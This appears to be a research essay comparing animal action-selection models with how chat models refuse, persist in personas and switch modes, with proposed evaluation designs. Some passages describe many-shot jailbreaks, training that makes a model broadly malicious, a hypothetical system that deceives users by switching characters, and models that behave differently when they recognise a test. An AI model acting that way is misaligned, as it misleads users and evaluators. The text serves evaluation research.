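Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness, general information scores 0.6, and a refusal with alternatives scores 0.3. For a harmless request, all three score 1 for safety. Their safety scores are 0.3, 0.9 and 1 for an ambiguous request, and 0, 0.2 and 1 for a harmful one. These invented scores give the following rewards.

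| Request | Full answer | General information | Refusal with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Harmful | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

General information is the most rewarded reply only when the request is ambiguous. A model trained this way would give third replies, which neither comply nor refuse, to requests in the middle of the range because those replies had earned more reward there. Disinhibition predicts the same pattern, so a peak in third replies where the tendencies to comply and refuse are balanced can't show that conflict released them.

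OpenAI's researchers also compared a model trained to comply or refuse with one trained on the new reward. The two differed only in their safety training. The researchers tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, the new training raised average helpfulness by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, because the model offered cautions and alternatives where the other simply refused. The gains on ambiguous and harmless prompts were small.

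Training can produce many redirected replies where the case for refusing is strongest, which is not where displacement would be expected. But the comparison is limited because a bare refusal scores 1, which left malicious prompts the most room for improvement, and because average helpfulness doesn't measure how often each type of reply occurs.

Training may reward even talk about the model's rules, since Yuan and colleagues count transparent, well-reasoned refusals as a form of help. To separate displacement from training as explanations, we need a kind of reply that earns less reward than both a plain answer and a plain refusal. If the model still gives that reply most often when the pulls towards answering and refusing are balanced, that would favour displacement. If third replies disappear when they stop being useful, training is the better explanation. An experimenter could use requests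 that leave little room for a useful partial answer, such as a request for the code to a particular door.

### Studies that vary the balance

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a graded test. It tested 20 models on harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. When the request was ambiguous, the models answered directly 22% of the time, gave high-level information 22% of the time, and turned the request into a safer task and helped with that 54% of the time. They hardly ever refused.

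About three-quarters of these replies neither answered directly nor refused, but most gave concrete help. That looks more like the behaviour OpenAI rewards than like pecking at the ground. The high-level answers were often a poor compromise: a judge model rated 58% of them unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of reframed answers. Uppaal and colleagues classified reply types only for the ambiguous versions, so we can't tell whether replies that neither answered directly nor refused were less common for the clearer versions on either side.

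*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) used prompts at four levels of severity, from safe to high. People labelled 1,250 replies from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 for severity and relevance. Only 2.3% received the lowest relevance score. But that score covers both unrelated replies, which may be displacement, and generic refusals, which serve one side of the conflict. The main results also don't give relevance at each level of prompt severity. Severity is only one of the two pulls, so raising it doesn't necessarily bring them closer to balance.

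*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares refusals by topic. Requests about sexual and violent harm, which included some of the most explicit and severe, drew the most explicit refusals and the fewest replies that carried out an alternative. This fits the prediction that replies that neither comply nor refuse become rarer when refusal is strong. However, a trained policy would explain the result equally well, and the topics differ in much more than severity.

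Another way to create balance is to give a model two opposed instructions. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, did this with simple pairs, such as writing entirely in capitals and entirely in lower case, and counted the replies that satisfied neither. That count included replies that mixed the two cases, so it can't distinguish a compromise from an irrelevant third activity. One instruction was also supposed to take priority, so the two weren't meant to be equal.

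In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026; a different Lee) did give the two sides equal authority. They assigned five small or mid-sized models pairs of opposed personas, such as a cautious risk-avoider and a bold risk-taker, then gave them ordinary tasks. The models followed one persona in 45% of replies, blended the two in 30% and presented each in turn in 23%. They refused, deflected or asked which persona to follow in only 2%. When the pair was a maximally helpful assistant and a safety-first one, about 42% of replies blended the two.

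Half of the replies to tasks mentioned tension between the personas, but nearly all of them still dealt with the task. If balanced pulls readily released a third activity, we would expect to see it in more than 2% of replies. However, equal authority doesn't guarantee equal pull, and the models clearly favoured one persona in some pairs. The tasks for the two assistants were also safe to answer, so caution may never have had much pull. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that raises the value of helping and the risk of harm separately, in steps, and counts the replies that serve neither helpfulness nor caution.

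## Inference about character as a rival explanation

The persona selection model explains persona changes without appealing to competing drives. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compare a chat model to an author writing one character, the assistant. Anything in the transcript can change what sort of character the assistant seems to be, and the replies change with it. On this account, a model keeps playing a smuggler because the conversation so far reads like a conversation with a smuggler.

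The theory has four formal premises:

1. Pre-training teaches the network a range of characters, some more probable than others. At this stage the assistant could turn out to be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training acts as evidence about the assistant. Each training example makes the characters who would have given that reply more probable, and the others less.
3. What remains is still a range of possible assistants, so chance and the content of a conversation affect which one appears.
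4. The way to predict a reply is to ask what the assistant, as the network represents it, would do.

Only the third premise is directly about switching. Marks and colleagues use it to explain many-shot jailbreaks, in which a user fills the prompt with invented exchanges where the assistant answers harmful questions, then asks a real one. On their account, the invented exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this assistant answers everything.

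The range of possible assistants may also be wider than developers intend. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* (2026) suggests that the people who rate replies during post-training disagree about what makes a reply good. Their conflicting ratings could produce a model that plays noticeably different characters in different contexts.

### The best evidence comes from training

When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Training another model to use archaic names for birds led it to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. These results make sense if the network infers what sort of person would write such things, but not much sense if training only adds habits one at a time.

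Training a model on insecure code can make it broadly malicious, but training on the same code does not have this effect if the user in the examples explicitly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to act, rather than to bully, by playing a bully in a school play.

Some evidence from inside the networks also supports character inference. In GPT-4o, one feature largely controlled how malicious the model became after bad training, and the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The Assistant Axis also exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. But Marks and colleagues warn that features reused from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so current methods may overstate how much a network reuses.

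One objection to the theory is that it explains results after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the model had stayed harmless, a supporter could have said the theory predicted that too. The best reply is that malice only has to become more probable than it was before, and that the training examples contained flaws nobody had asked for. It would have been harder to make the theory fit either outcome with the bird names, since few modern writers use them. Still, a surprising prediction made in advance would be stronger evidence than any of these results.

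All of this evidence concerns training. It makes the third premise more plausible, but it doesn't show how much one turn of a conversation can change the character.

### Refusal fits the theory less well than persona does

When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself and apologised. People rarely change their minds like this about a simple sum. Marks and colleagues suspect that the network represented the assistant in two inconsistent ways, as knowledgeable and as someone who says "no" to yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. An ethologist could equally describe two competing tendencies, though the model stayed in answering mode throughout.

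Other awkward results occur when the assistant isn't speaking. In one test, a user offered a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's message, which broke off just before the result. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the same network before post-training was usually close to even.

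The same model also changed the subject every time it continued a document that began as instructions for making anthrax. No user or assistant appeared in that text, so it's hard to see this as a character declining a request. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. They also say post-training could add something like a content filter. Refusal is among the behaviours related to features that appear only after post-training, although one study put such features at under 1% of the total.

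So the theory may explain why a model starts talking like a smuggler without fully explaining why it refuses. A compliant persona suppresses refusal, but this could be either because the model is playing a character who answers everything or because the persona weakens a filter.

*On the functional self of LLMs* (2025) raises the separate question of whether a model has lasting values and preferences that differ from those of its assistant persona. For example, when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, they tend to drift into talk of spiritual bliss, which isn't how a helpful assistant normally behaves. The essay leaves three possibilities open: a distinct self, a self that is the same as the assistant, and no consistent self at all. If the model has a distinct self, some tendencies should survive a change of persona, and knowing which character is speaking won't be enough to predict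 the reply.

### Ten turns in character

Inference alone can keep a model in a mode. Suppose the only two possibilities are that the model is writing a smuggler or a plain assistant, and let $p$ be the probability of the smuggler given the transcript. The log-odds are

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log odds, $L$, are 0 when the two are equally probable. Each turn in character adds 1, and each contrary turn subtracts 1. After ten turns in character, $L$ is 10 and the odds are about 22,000 to 1 for the smuggler. Nine contrary turns then bring $L$ down to 1, which still makes the smuggler the better guess, at 73%. A tenth returns the odds to even.

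Only the text has built up, although an observer might say that the model had built up a drive to play the smuggler. At $L = 10$, the model would speak as the assistant only about once in 22,000 replies, so the contrary turns would have to come from the user or from an experimenter who types them into the history.

The exit can be fast, since a message like "Stop the story, I have a real question" might subtract 12 at once. Inference can therefore produce both long bouts and sudden switches. It is also compatible with the finding that the latest message predicts most of a model's position on the Assistant Axis.

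Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested an equation of this kind. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, some typical of a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Before each question, they put up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had given the answers of that persona. They also steered the model towards or away from the persona. Their equation for the log-odds of the persona is

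$$L = b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the starting point, $m$ is the strength of steering, $N$ is the number of earlier exchanges, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Steering therefore acts like a change in the starting point, and the exchanges act like evidence. With $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the persona becomes the better guess after 16 exchanges. If steering adds 1, it takes only 9.

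The equation predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. It also predicted how many exchanges it took for the persona to take over. Two other models of similar size behaved in much the same way. A high correlation was easier to get because the equation used four fitted constants to describe smooth curves, and Bigelow and colleagues fitted them to averages. Still, the result shows that persona can depend on the amount of earlier text in a regular way.

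It also qualifies the simple example, because evidence grew more slowly than the number of exchanges. Every exchange supported the persona, so nobody learned how many contrary ones would undo the effect. The answer depends on how the model weighs old and new text:

- If more text reduces the weight of every turn equally, which is how Bigelow and colleagues derive their equation, ten contrary turns still undo ten.
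- If each turn keeps its weight but later turns add less, it can take far more. When the total weight grows as the square root of the number of turns, undoing ten takes thirty.
- If old turns lose 10% of their weight with every new one, five are enough.

### How the chance of leaving changes with time

Three accounts of why a bout continues differ on how the chance of leaving changes as it goes on. If an activity satisfies a need, each turn leaves less reason to continue, so the chance rises. If the current mode has a constant bonus, the chance stays flat, as it did in the mice that chose between food and water, where it was about 6% per choice. If every turn adds evidence about the character, the chance falls.

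The table gives an invented example of each. In the first row, the current mode starts with a lead of 2 over its rival and loses 0.25 each turn, with the same random variation as in the dithering example. The last row uses the log-odds example and assumes that the probability of the model speaking as a character equals that character's probability given the transcript.

| Turns in the mode so far | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
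|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving if a need is being satisfied | 4% | 7% | 16% | 50% |
| Chance of leaving with constant persistence | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Chance of leaving as evidence accumulates | 27% | 12% | 2% | 0.03% |

The test assumes that the cues are steady. If a user grows bored with the smuggler after eight turns, the chance of leaving the persona will rise whatever is happening in the model. The test also assumes that each turn provides about as much evidence about the character as the last.

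Pooling different conversations can also produce a false result. Suppose half of them have a constant 30% chance of ending at every turn and the other half a constant 2%. The combined chance starts at 16%. After eight turns, most of the remaining conversations are from the 2% group, so the combined chance is below 4%, even though nothing has accumulated within any conversation. An experimenter can avoid this by writing histories of different lengths and asking for one reply to each, so that the later turns aren't limited to conversations that happened to last.

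Limited attention to old text would make the test even less clear. If old evidence loses half its weight with each new turn, the log-odds can't rise above 2. The chance of leaving then falls from 27% after one turn to 13% after four and 12% after eight, where it levels off and looks like constant persistence. A role that rests on one instruction at the start could also weaken as the conversation grows, which would make leaving more likely over time, as if the model had satisfied a need.

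Flat and falling curves each have a second explanation too. The mice were satisfying hunger and thirst, yet their chance of switching hardly changed during a bout, so a flat curve doesn't rule out a need. In Houston and Sumida's model, feedback grows over the first few mouthfuls, which would make an animal less likely to leave at first, without any inference.

Bigelow and colleagues' experiment is close to this test, because they supplied the histories and measured the next answer. Out-of-character answers became less likely as the number of exchanges rose, which is better explained by accumulating evidence than by constant persistence. However, the answers were "yes" or "no", the models were small, and the models rarely adopt those personas by default. Nobody seems to have run the test on refusals or on role-play in an ordinary conversation.

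### Nothing in a chat model runs low

The main objection to attributing drives to chat models is that refusing does not deplete anything that answering would restore. The simulated agents in *The Long-Term Efficacy of "Social Buffering" in Artificial Social Agents* have two internal needs, for energy and for social contact, and choose their behaviour to reduce the shortfall in each. A plain chat model has no such needs, so fifty refusals make its transcript longer without increasing any need to answer.

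Many models of action selection can do without a deficit, though. The selector in the robot of Prescott and colleagues favours the action with the most support, wherever that support comes from. Even Marshall and colleagues' equations for hunger and thirst still work if $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for cues in the text. Without the term for changing deficits, the difference between the two drives, $D = v_1 - v_2$, follows

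$$\dot D = c_2(x_1 - x_2) + (c_3 - c_4)D$$

If inhibition and decay are equally strong, $c_3 - c_4$ is zero and $D$ adds up the cues. With +1 for each turn in character and −1 for each contrary turn, this is the same sum as in the log-odds example. If inhibition is weaker than decay, old cues fade, as they would with limited attention. If inhibition is stronger, an early lead grows by itself, as it did in the simulated animal. Two drives that inhibit each other can therefore follow the same arithmetic as an inference between two characters, and we may not be able to tell from replies alone which description is right.

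The objection still weakens the drive account somewhat. An animal stops drinking because it has drunk enough, but without a deficit, a mode can end only by chance or when the cues change. The closest thing a chat model has to satisfaction is a record in the transcript that something has been done. Once a model has warned the user about a medicine, the warning is in the transcript and there is less reason to repeat it. So for warnings, the chance of stopping might rise after all, and either theory could explain why.

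### Selection without a selector

Neither account requires the network to have a part that chooses. Seth (2007), in *The ecology of action selection*, argues that animals don't choose between behaviours as such, because a behaviour is what an observer sees when a brain, body and environment interact. The mechanism underneath may contain nothing that corresponds to the behaviour.

Seth showed how this could work with a simulated agent on two wheels. It had sensors for two kinds of food and for traps, and a battery for each kind of food. Nine links, always active, ran from the sensors to each wheel, and the wheel's speed depended on the sum of their signals. Battery levels could change how strongly a link responded. An evolutionary program kept the agents that stayed well charged and out of the traps, and good ones appeared after about 200 generations. No part of such an agent compares eating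 with escaping, though someone watching might say that it decides to look for food and then decides to avoid a trap. *Evolving action selection and selective attention without action, attention, or selection* reports that a minimal design of this kind supports the full range of action-selection phenomena.

This agent's batteries do run down, so it is relevant only to the question about the selector, not the one about the missing deficit. It also shows only that a selector is unnecessary in a simple world. Prescott and colleagues mention the opposing argument that separate, specialised parts have their own advantages.

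In a chat model, the persona selection model can also work without any part that selects a persona. If $c$ is a character, the probability of a reply is

$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{transcript}) = \sum_c P(\text{reply} \mid c)\,P(c \mid \text{transcript})$$

Every character contributes to the prediction of the next token in proportion to its probability. The token drawn at random fits some characters better than others, so adding it to the text makes the next draw more one-sided. This could be why one opening sentence settled whether a small model answered the request about identity theft.

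Marks and colleagues consider a version with a selector, which they call the router view. Suppose a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character lies, but the system still deceives the user. A mechanism that made such switches would be a true action selector, and studying Alice or Bob alone would not reveal it. It is unknown whether current models contain one. In one small model, disabling a single attention head barely changed refusals, which makes a simple central switch less likely in that model.

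### What a past turn contributes

In both the persistence and inference accounts, earlier text can hold a model in one mode, and a small change can switch it to another when the two are nearly balanced. Neither account requires a separate selector. They differ in why a past turn matters, which depends on the mode the model was in under the persistence account and on how much the turn reveals about the character under the inference account.

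An experimenter could test this difference with a game in which the user tells the assistant to refuse everything. After the assistant refuses ten harmless requests, the user ends the game and asks for something borderline. If refusing persists because it was the current mode, the ten refusals should make another one more likely. If the model infers character, they should have little effect because the user asked for them, just as training on insecure code has little effect when the user in the training examples asks for it. The experimenter would have to compare the result with what happens after ten refusals that nobody requested.

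Turn order should also affect the two explanations' predictions differently. If a model infers character by weighting all past turns equally, ten turns in character followed by ten contrary ones leave the same log-odds as those twenty turns shuffled. A bonus for the current mode depends on which turn came last. Inference that gives more weight to recent text would produce an intermediate order effect, so only finding that shuffling has no effect would be clear evidence against a bonus.

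Inference about character explains Jordan's results better than simple persistence does. In those results, an earlier refusal made some models less likely to answer and others more likely. Depending on the model, the refusal may be evidence of a strict assistant or merely of a careful one. But this means the theory can fit either result once it is known. To predict the direction, researchers would have to measure what a refusal implies about the assistant before looking at the next reply, for example by asking the model unrelated questions about its character right after the refusal. No published study of refusal seems to have done this.

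## How to test for these failures in an evaluation

An evaluator can test most of these predictions with ordinary access to a chat model, as long as the interface lets them write earlier turns by hand. The five procedures below test predictions from the animal models and their rivals. Researchers have tried parts of these procedures on chat models, mostly to study wrong answers, but nobody seems to have run all five on persona or refusal.

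### Raise a cue, then lower it

An evaluator can write nine requests on one subject, graded from harmless to alarming, and send them in rising order in some conversations and in falling order in others. Hysteresis predicts that the model will switch at a more alarming request in the rising order than in the falling order.

Because replies vary, comparing refusal rates at every level is better than looking for one switching point. Suppose the model refuses 10%, 30% and 70% of requests at levels 4, 5 and 6 as the level rises, and 50%, 80% and 90% at the same levels as it falls. The differences are 40, 50 and 20 percentage points, which add up to 110. If the rates are equal at all other levels, the switching points are on average 1.1 levels apart. Subaharan used the same kind of measure, the area between the falling and recovering curves, for a mood added from outside the model. The area was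 4.36 with simple persistence and 21.19 with the most momentum.

The falling order is flawed because the alarming requests stay in the transcript, and a user who has just asked how to poison a neighbour deserves less trust when he asks which garden plants are toxic. Having the user retract the earlier message doesn't help much. In Shnaidman's experiment on false claims, a retraction restored the model's normal answers in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and question set.

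The cue is better placed in the system prompt, which the experimenter can rewrite before every turn. For example, a pharmacy assistant's system prompt could give the current risk of medicine theft on a scale from 1 to 9, while customers keep asking similar questions about doses. Each new level replaces the old one, so the conversation is the only record of earlier turns. As a control, the experimenter can repeat both orders with neutral filler in place of the model's earlier replies. Any difference that remains between the two orders can't come from the model's earlier mode.

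The speed of the change matters too. *Decision-Related Cognitive Signatures from Fast-Slow Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study, points out that the observed switching points depend partly on how the experimenter moves the cue. Running the test with one message per level and again with three would help check for this. If the gap shrinks at the slower speed, the model may only have been lagging behind the cue. No gap at either speed, or a gap in the opposite direction, counts against hysteresis.

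### Replace one earlier reply

One test uses two copies of a conversation in which a user makes two borderline requests. The user messages are identical, but the model refuses the first request in one copy and answers it in the other. The evaluator generates replies to the second request in each copy and compares how often the model answers. Persistence predicts fewer answers after the refusal. Equal rates, or more answers after the refusal, would count against persistence.

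*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of changing a message with the history fixed from the effect of changing the history with the message fixed. This procedure measures the effect of history. It also avoids a weakness of Jordan's refused-request experiment, in which the earlier user messages differed between conditions.

An experimenter can make two copies of a plain chat conversation that differ in only one reply, so that reply must be the cause of any reliable difference in what follows. The experimenter should turn off memory and preserved reasoning so that they don't introduce other differences. Animal researchers can't change an animal's history this way. To give a mouse a history of drinking, they have to let it drink, which also takes time and makes it less thirsty.

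The comparison still needs a rerun of the unedited conversation. Li and colleagues edited conversations that had gone badly, and a second attempt at a bad conversation often goes better by chance. For 40 conversations with one model, they therefore compared the edited versions with unedited reruns. Replacing one reply still raised the average score by 0.085 more than rerunning alone. Of 219 replacements, 57 helped and 35 did harm. Reruns can differ even when the software is set to always pick the most probable token. In a check of 60 edits with large effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

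Deleting a reply instead of replacing it also shifts the position of the remaining text in the input, which might affect the model. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) checked this with models that answer questions about videos. Deleting the models' earlier replies raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Hiding the replies while keeping everything else in place gave similar gains, so the shift in position didn't cause the improvement.

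A more serious problem is that a model may treat a reply it didn't write differently from its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models for simple preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text that argued for the option each model normally rejected. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, the model returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases without identifying the reply as inserted. So if an inserted refusal has no effect, the model may have disregarded it.

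Wang and colleagues also found that models almost never mention a replaced reply unless someone asks, so an experimenter can't rely on them to report it. Some of the clues that a reply had been replaced were trivial. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to the replies, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for disowning those replies. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) also reports that post-trained models recognise their own output and react to it.

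The best remedy is to insert only replies that the model wrote itself. If a model sometimes answers a borderline request and sometimes refuses it, the experimenter can collect both kinds of reply from fresh conversations and insert one of each. This limits the test to borderline requests, but persistence should matter most there.

Another control is to attribute the same words to someone else. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), models that had accepted a false claim repeated it in 70 of 167 cases when the history kept their own false answer, and in 13 cases when the history presented the claim as an unverified quotation. That comparison changed both who had made the claim and how reliable it sounded. For refusals, an experimenter could put the same refusal either in the model's earlier turn or in a user message that quotes another assistant. If both have the same effect, the model is responding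 to the content of the refusal rather than to its own earlier mode.

### Measure the chance of leaving a mode

One test uses histories in which the model has spent 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns in a role. Each history ends with the same question, which both the character and the assistant could answer, and the evaluator counts how often the model answers out of character. If that rate clearly falls as the histories get longer, the result counts against the explanation that the current mode gets a constant bonus. A flat rate counts against the explanation that evidence about the character builds up steadily over the turns.

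Longer histories also contain more text, which alone might affect the model. The control is a set of equally long histories in which the model spoke as the assistant until the last turn, then took on the role. If the chance of leaving depends on the length of the transcript and not on the time spent in the role, the two sets will give the same curve.

An evaluator who only has recordings of real conversations can still calculate the chance of leaving a mode on a given turn, but has to divide by the number of conversations still in the mode at the start of that turn. Suppose 20 of 100 conversations left a role on the first turn and 16 left on the second. Only 80 were still in the role when the second turn began, so the chance of leaving was 20% both times.

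Some conversations end while the model is still in the mode being measured. In the suicide-referral audit by Nepal and colleagues, for example, the script moved on after the tenth refusal even if the chatbot was still recommending outside help. Counting these as bouts of exactly ten turns would make the most persistent chatbots look less persistent than they are. These conversations should count as still in the mode up to the tenth turn and be left out of the calculation after that.

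### Interrupt and wait for a return

An evaluator can start a practice interview in French with ten planned questions, and interrupt it with one, five or twenty unrelated questions in English. The evaluator then sends a message that fits either topic, such as "OK, thanks", and records whether the chat model resumes the interview. The feedback model of animals predicts fewer returns after longer interruptions, so it would count against the analogy if the chat model didn't resume the interview less often as the interruptions got longer.

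The test needs two controls. In one, the user says "OK, thanks" without any interruption, which shows how often the model would have continued anyway. In the other, the interview is already finished when the interruption begins. A model that resumes a finished interview is responding to the French text in the transcript rather than to an unfinished task.

An evaluation can test for flexible latching, in which an interrupted animal gives up a need it has nearly satisfied, by varying when the interruption comes. By analogy, a model should drop the interview more readily after nine of the ten questions than after two. But nine numbered questions also strongly cue a tenth, so if the model returns to the interview more often after nine, it is probably completing a pattern in the text.

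The evaluator should also decide in advance how many replies to check for a return. Conditions are comparable only if that number is the same, because a model has more chances to return in ten replies than in one.

### Vary the value of helping and the risk separately

An experimenter looking for replies that serve neither side of a conflict needs to control both sides. Suppose the model is a building's assistant and its system prompt contains the code to a flat. A code leaves little room for a useful partial answer. The user's reason for wanting it ranges from a forgotten book to a toddler locked inside, and the evidence that the user lives there ranges from a verified account to none at all. With five steps in each range, there are 25 combinations.

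The measure is the share of replies that neither give the code, nor decline, nor help in some other way. A long account of the building's security policy would be one such reply, but calling the fire brigade for the toddler would count as help. Displacement predicts that this share peaks where the pulls toward giving the code and declining are balanced, so a more urgent reason should move the peak to a higher level of risk. If the share simply rises with risk, whatever the user's reason, that counts against displacement.

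The experimenter should find the balanced combinations in a separate set of conversations, in which the model must either give the code or decline. Otherwise the experimenter would be using the same replies both to define the balance and to test the prediction.

Existing scoring schemes would miss these replies. Jordan's judges labelled each reply "complied", "partial", "refused" or "clarify", and had to count an offer to do a different task as a refusal. Asif and colleagues improve on counting refusals. They use a written policy to separate correct refusals from needless ones, and they set aside runs that failed for technical reasons. But they have no category for a reply that serves neither side, so an evaluator would have to add one and check that people can apply it consistently.

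### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a model complies with 30% of requests in one condition, and we want to detect a rise to 45% in another. We want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of independent conversations needed in each condition, or arm, is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

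Here $p_1$ is 0.30, $p_2$ is 0.45 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.375. The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% level and 80% power. The numerator is about 3.65 and the denominator is 0.0225, so each arm needs about 163 conversations. Detecting a rise half as large, to 37.5%, takes about 623 per arm. Distinguishing a 6% chance of leaving a mode from a 2% chance takes about 376 conversations for each length of history.

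These have to be independent conversations, and repeats of one prompt are not. Imagine ten prompts, of which the model always answers three and always refuses seven. Sixteen repeats of each make 160 conversations, but they contain no more information than the first ten. In less extreme cases, if each prompt has $k$ repeats and $\rho$ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt, the required number of conversations grows by a factor of

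$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

If each prompt is run once, each arm needs 163 conversations. If each prompt is run ten times and the repeats have a correlation of 0.5, each arm needs 5.5 times as many, or about 900 conversations on 90 prompts. Turns within a conversation depend on each other even more, so a twenty-turn conversation should count as one observation.

Using the same prompts in both arms helps, because it cancels out differences in how often the model answers each prompt to begin with. But prompts also differ in how strongly they respond to the manipulation. In Jordan's experiment, the effect of a refused larger request on Opus 5 had a standard deviation of 31.2 points across prompts. With 60 prompts, going from one repeat to ten reduced the margin of error from 12.9 points to 8.6. Unlimited repeats would have reduced it only to

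$$1.96 \times \frac{31.2}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 7.9$$

Spreading the same 600 conversations per condition over 600 similar prompts would have given a margin of about 4.1 points. Repeats are still useful for identifying borderline prompts, but after that the money is better spent on new prompts.

### Judges, filters, updates and models that recognise a test

Most evaluators use another model to classify replies, and its mistakes can hide an effect or create one. Jordan labelled 100 replies by hand without seeing the verdicts of the two judge models. The judges agreed on 89 replies, and their verdict matched Jordan's label on 81 of them. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges classified the reply as declining, but Jordan thought it complied. If judges miss a tenth of the replies that comply in both arms, true compliance rates of 30% and 45% are measured as 27% and 40.5%, and the test needs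 192 conversations per arm instead of 163.

Errors that differ between arms are worse, because they can produce a difference where none exists. In Jordan's run on public test prompts, the judges disagreed on 18.3% of replies to direct requests and 11.1% of replies later in a conversation. Dropping the disputed replies would have removed a larger share of the direct-request arm, so Jordan counted them as not complying and then checked whether other rules changed the result. Agreement also depends on the model being tested. When Rodríguez and colleagues had a second judge rescore 40 replies from each of eight models, agreement ranged from 67.5% to 95% and was lowest for the model that refused least often in conversation.

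A provider's filter may block a request before the model replies. Evaluators should log these blocks separately and report results with and without them. A filter can also block the judge. Google's filter returned an empty string to Jordan's judge instead of an error message, and poorly written software might have recorded that as a refusal.

Companies can also change a model without announcing it. Only one of the nine model names in Jordan's study referred to a fixed version. If an evaluator runs all the control conversations on Monday and all the others on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of history. Running the conditions in random order avoids this, and repeating a few control prompts at the end can reveal a change. Results for one release may not hold for the next, since *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that the influence of a model's earlier answers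 on later ones varies between models, releases and system prompts.

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Wang and colleagues examined evaluations that give a model a history of its own supposed misconduct and check whether it continues. In 88% of these transcripts, Opus 4.5 denied when asked afterwards that the earlier messages were its own. If it behaves well in such a test, that may be because it doesn't accept the history as its own. The researchers had no examples of real misconduct by the model, so they couldn't tell how often it would deny misconduct that really was its own.

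Warning models about inserted text before they replied made them detect more of it, but also made them disown more of the text they had written. An evaluator should therefore ask about inserted text only after recording the reply being evaluated. Simulated users should also vary their wording, because few real people use stock phrases to decline help ten times.

### When a single turn is enough

Testing refusals over several turns may add little to testing them in a single exchange. In September 2026, Rodríguez and colleagues compared how often models refused harmful agent tasks in the two settings. Across eight models, the two refusal rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Four models refused more often over several turns and four less often. In 88.5% of cases, a model either refused a task in both settings or refused it in neither.

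Much of even that small difference comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 7.5% of tasks in the single-turn test and 31.6% in the longer one. Without it, the average difference is about 0.038. By contrast, moving the same harmful requests from ordinary conversation to tool use lowered refusal rates by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. An evaluator with a small budget would therefore learn more about an agent by giving it tools than by adding turns.

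The researchers warn that this wasn't a controlled comparison, because the prompts and tools differed as well as the number of turns. The extra turns in the longer test came from the model carrying out its task, not from a user who argued, changed the subject or came back with a smaller request. We can therefore learn little from the result about carry-over from an earlier refusal or about returning after an interruption.

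*Knowledge After Collapse* isolated the effect of turns better by giving models the same misleading cues either one at a time or all together in the last message. Spreading them out made one small Qwen model adopt the false claim 27.3 percentage points more often. The other two models showed no statistically reliable difference. The effect of turns seems to depend on the model, so an evaluator has to check for it in each model tested.

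A single-turn test is enough to test how a model handles a complete request at the start of a conversation, or how its answers change with the wording of that request. It can also replace a longer test if a pilot on the same model and the same kind of request shows that conversation history makes too little difference to matter. The pilot has to be large enough to detect a difference that would matter. With 20 conversations per arm, it would usually miss even a 15-point effect. Testing claims about dithering, hysteresis or returning to a topic still requires a conversation history.

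Some tests of how conversation history affects the model need only one call per observation, as in a single-turn test, although the input is longer. To replace an earlier reply or measure the chance of leaving a role, the experimenter writes the history in advance and generates only the last reply.
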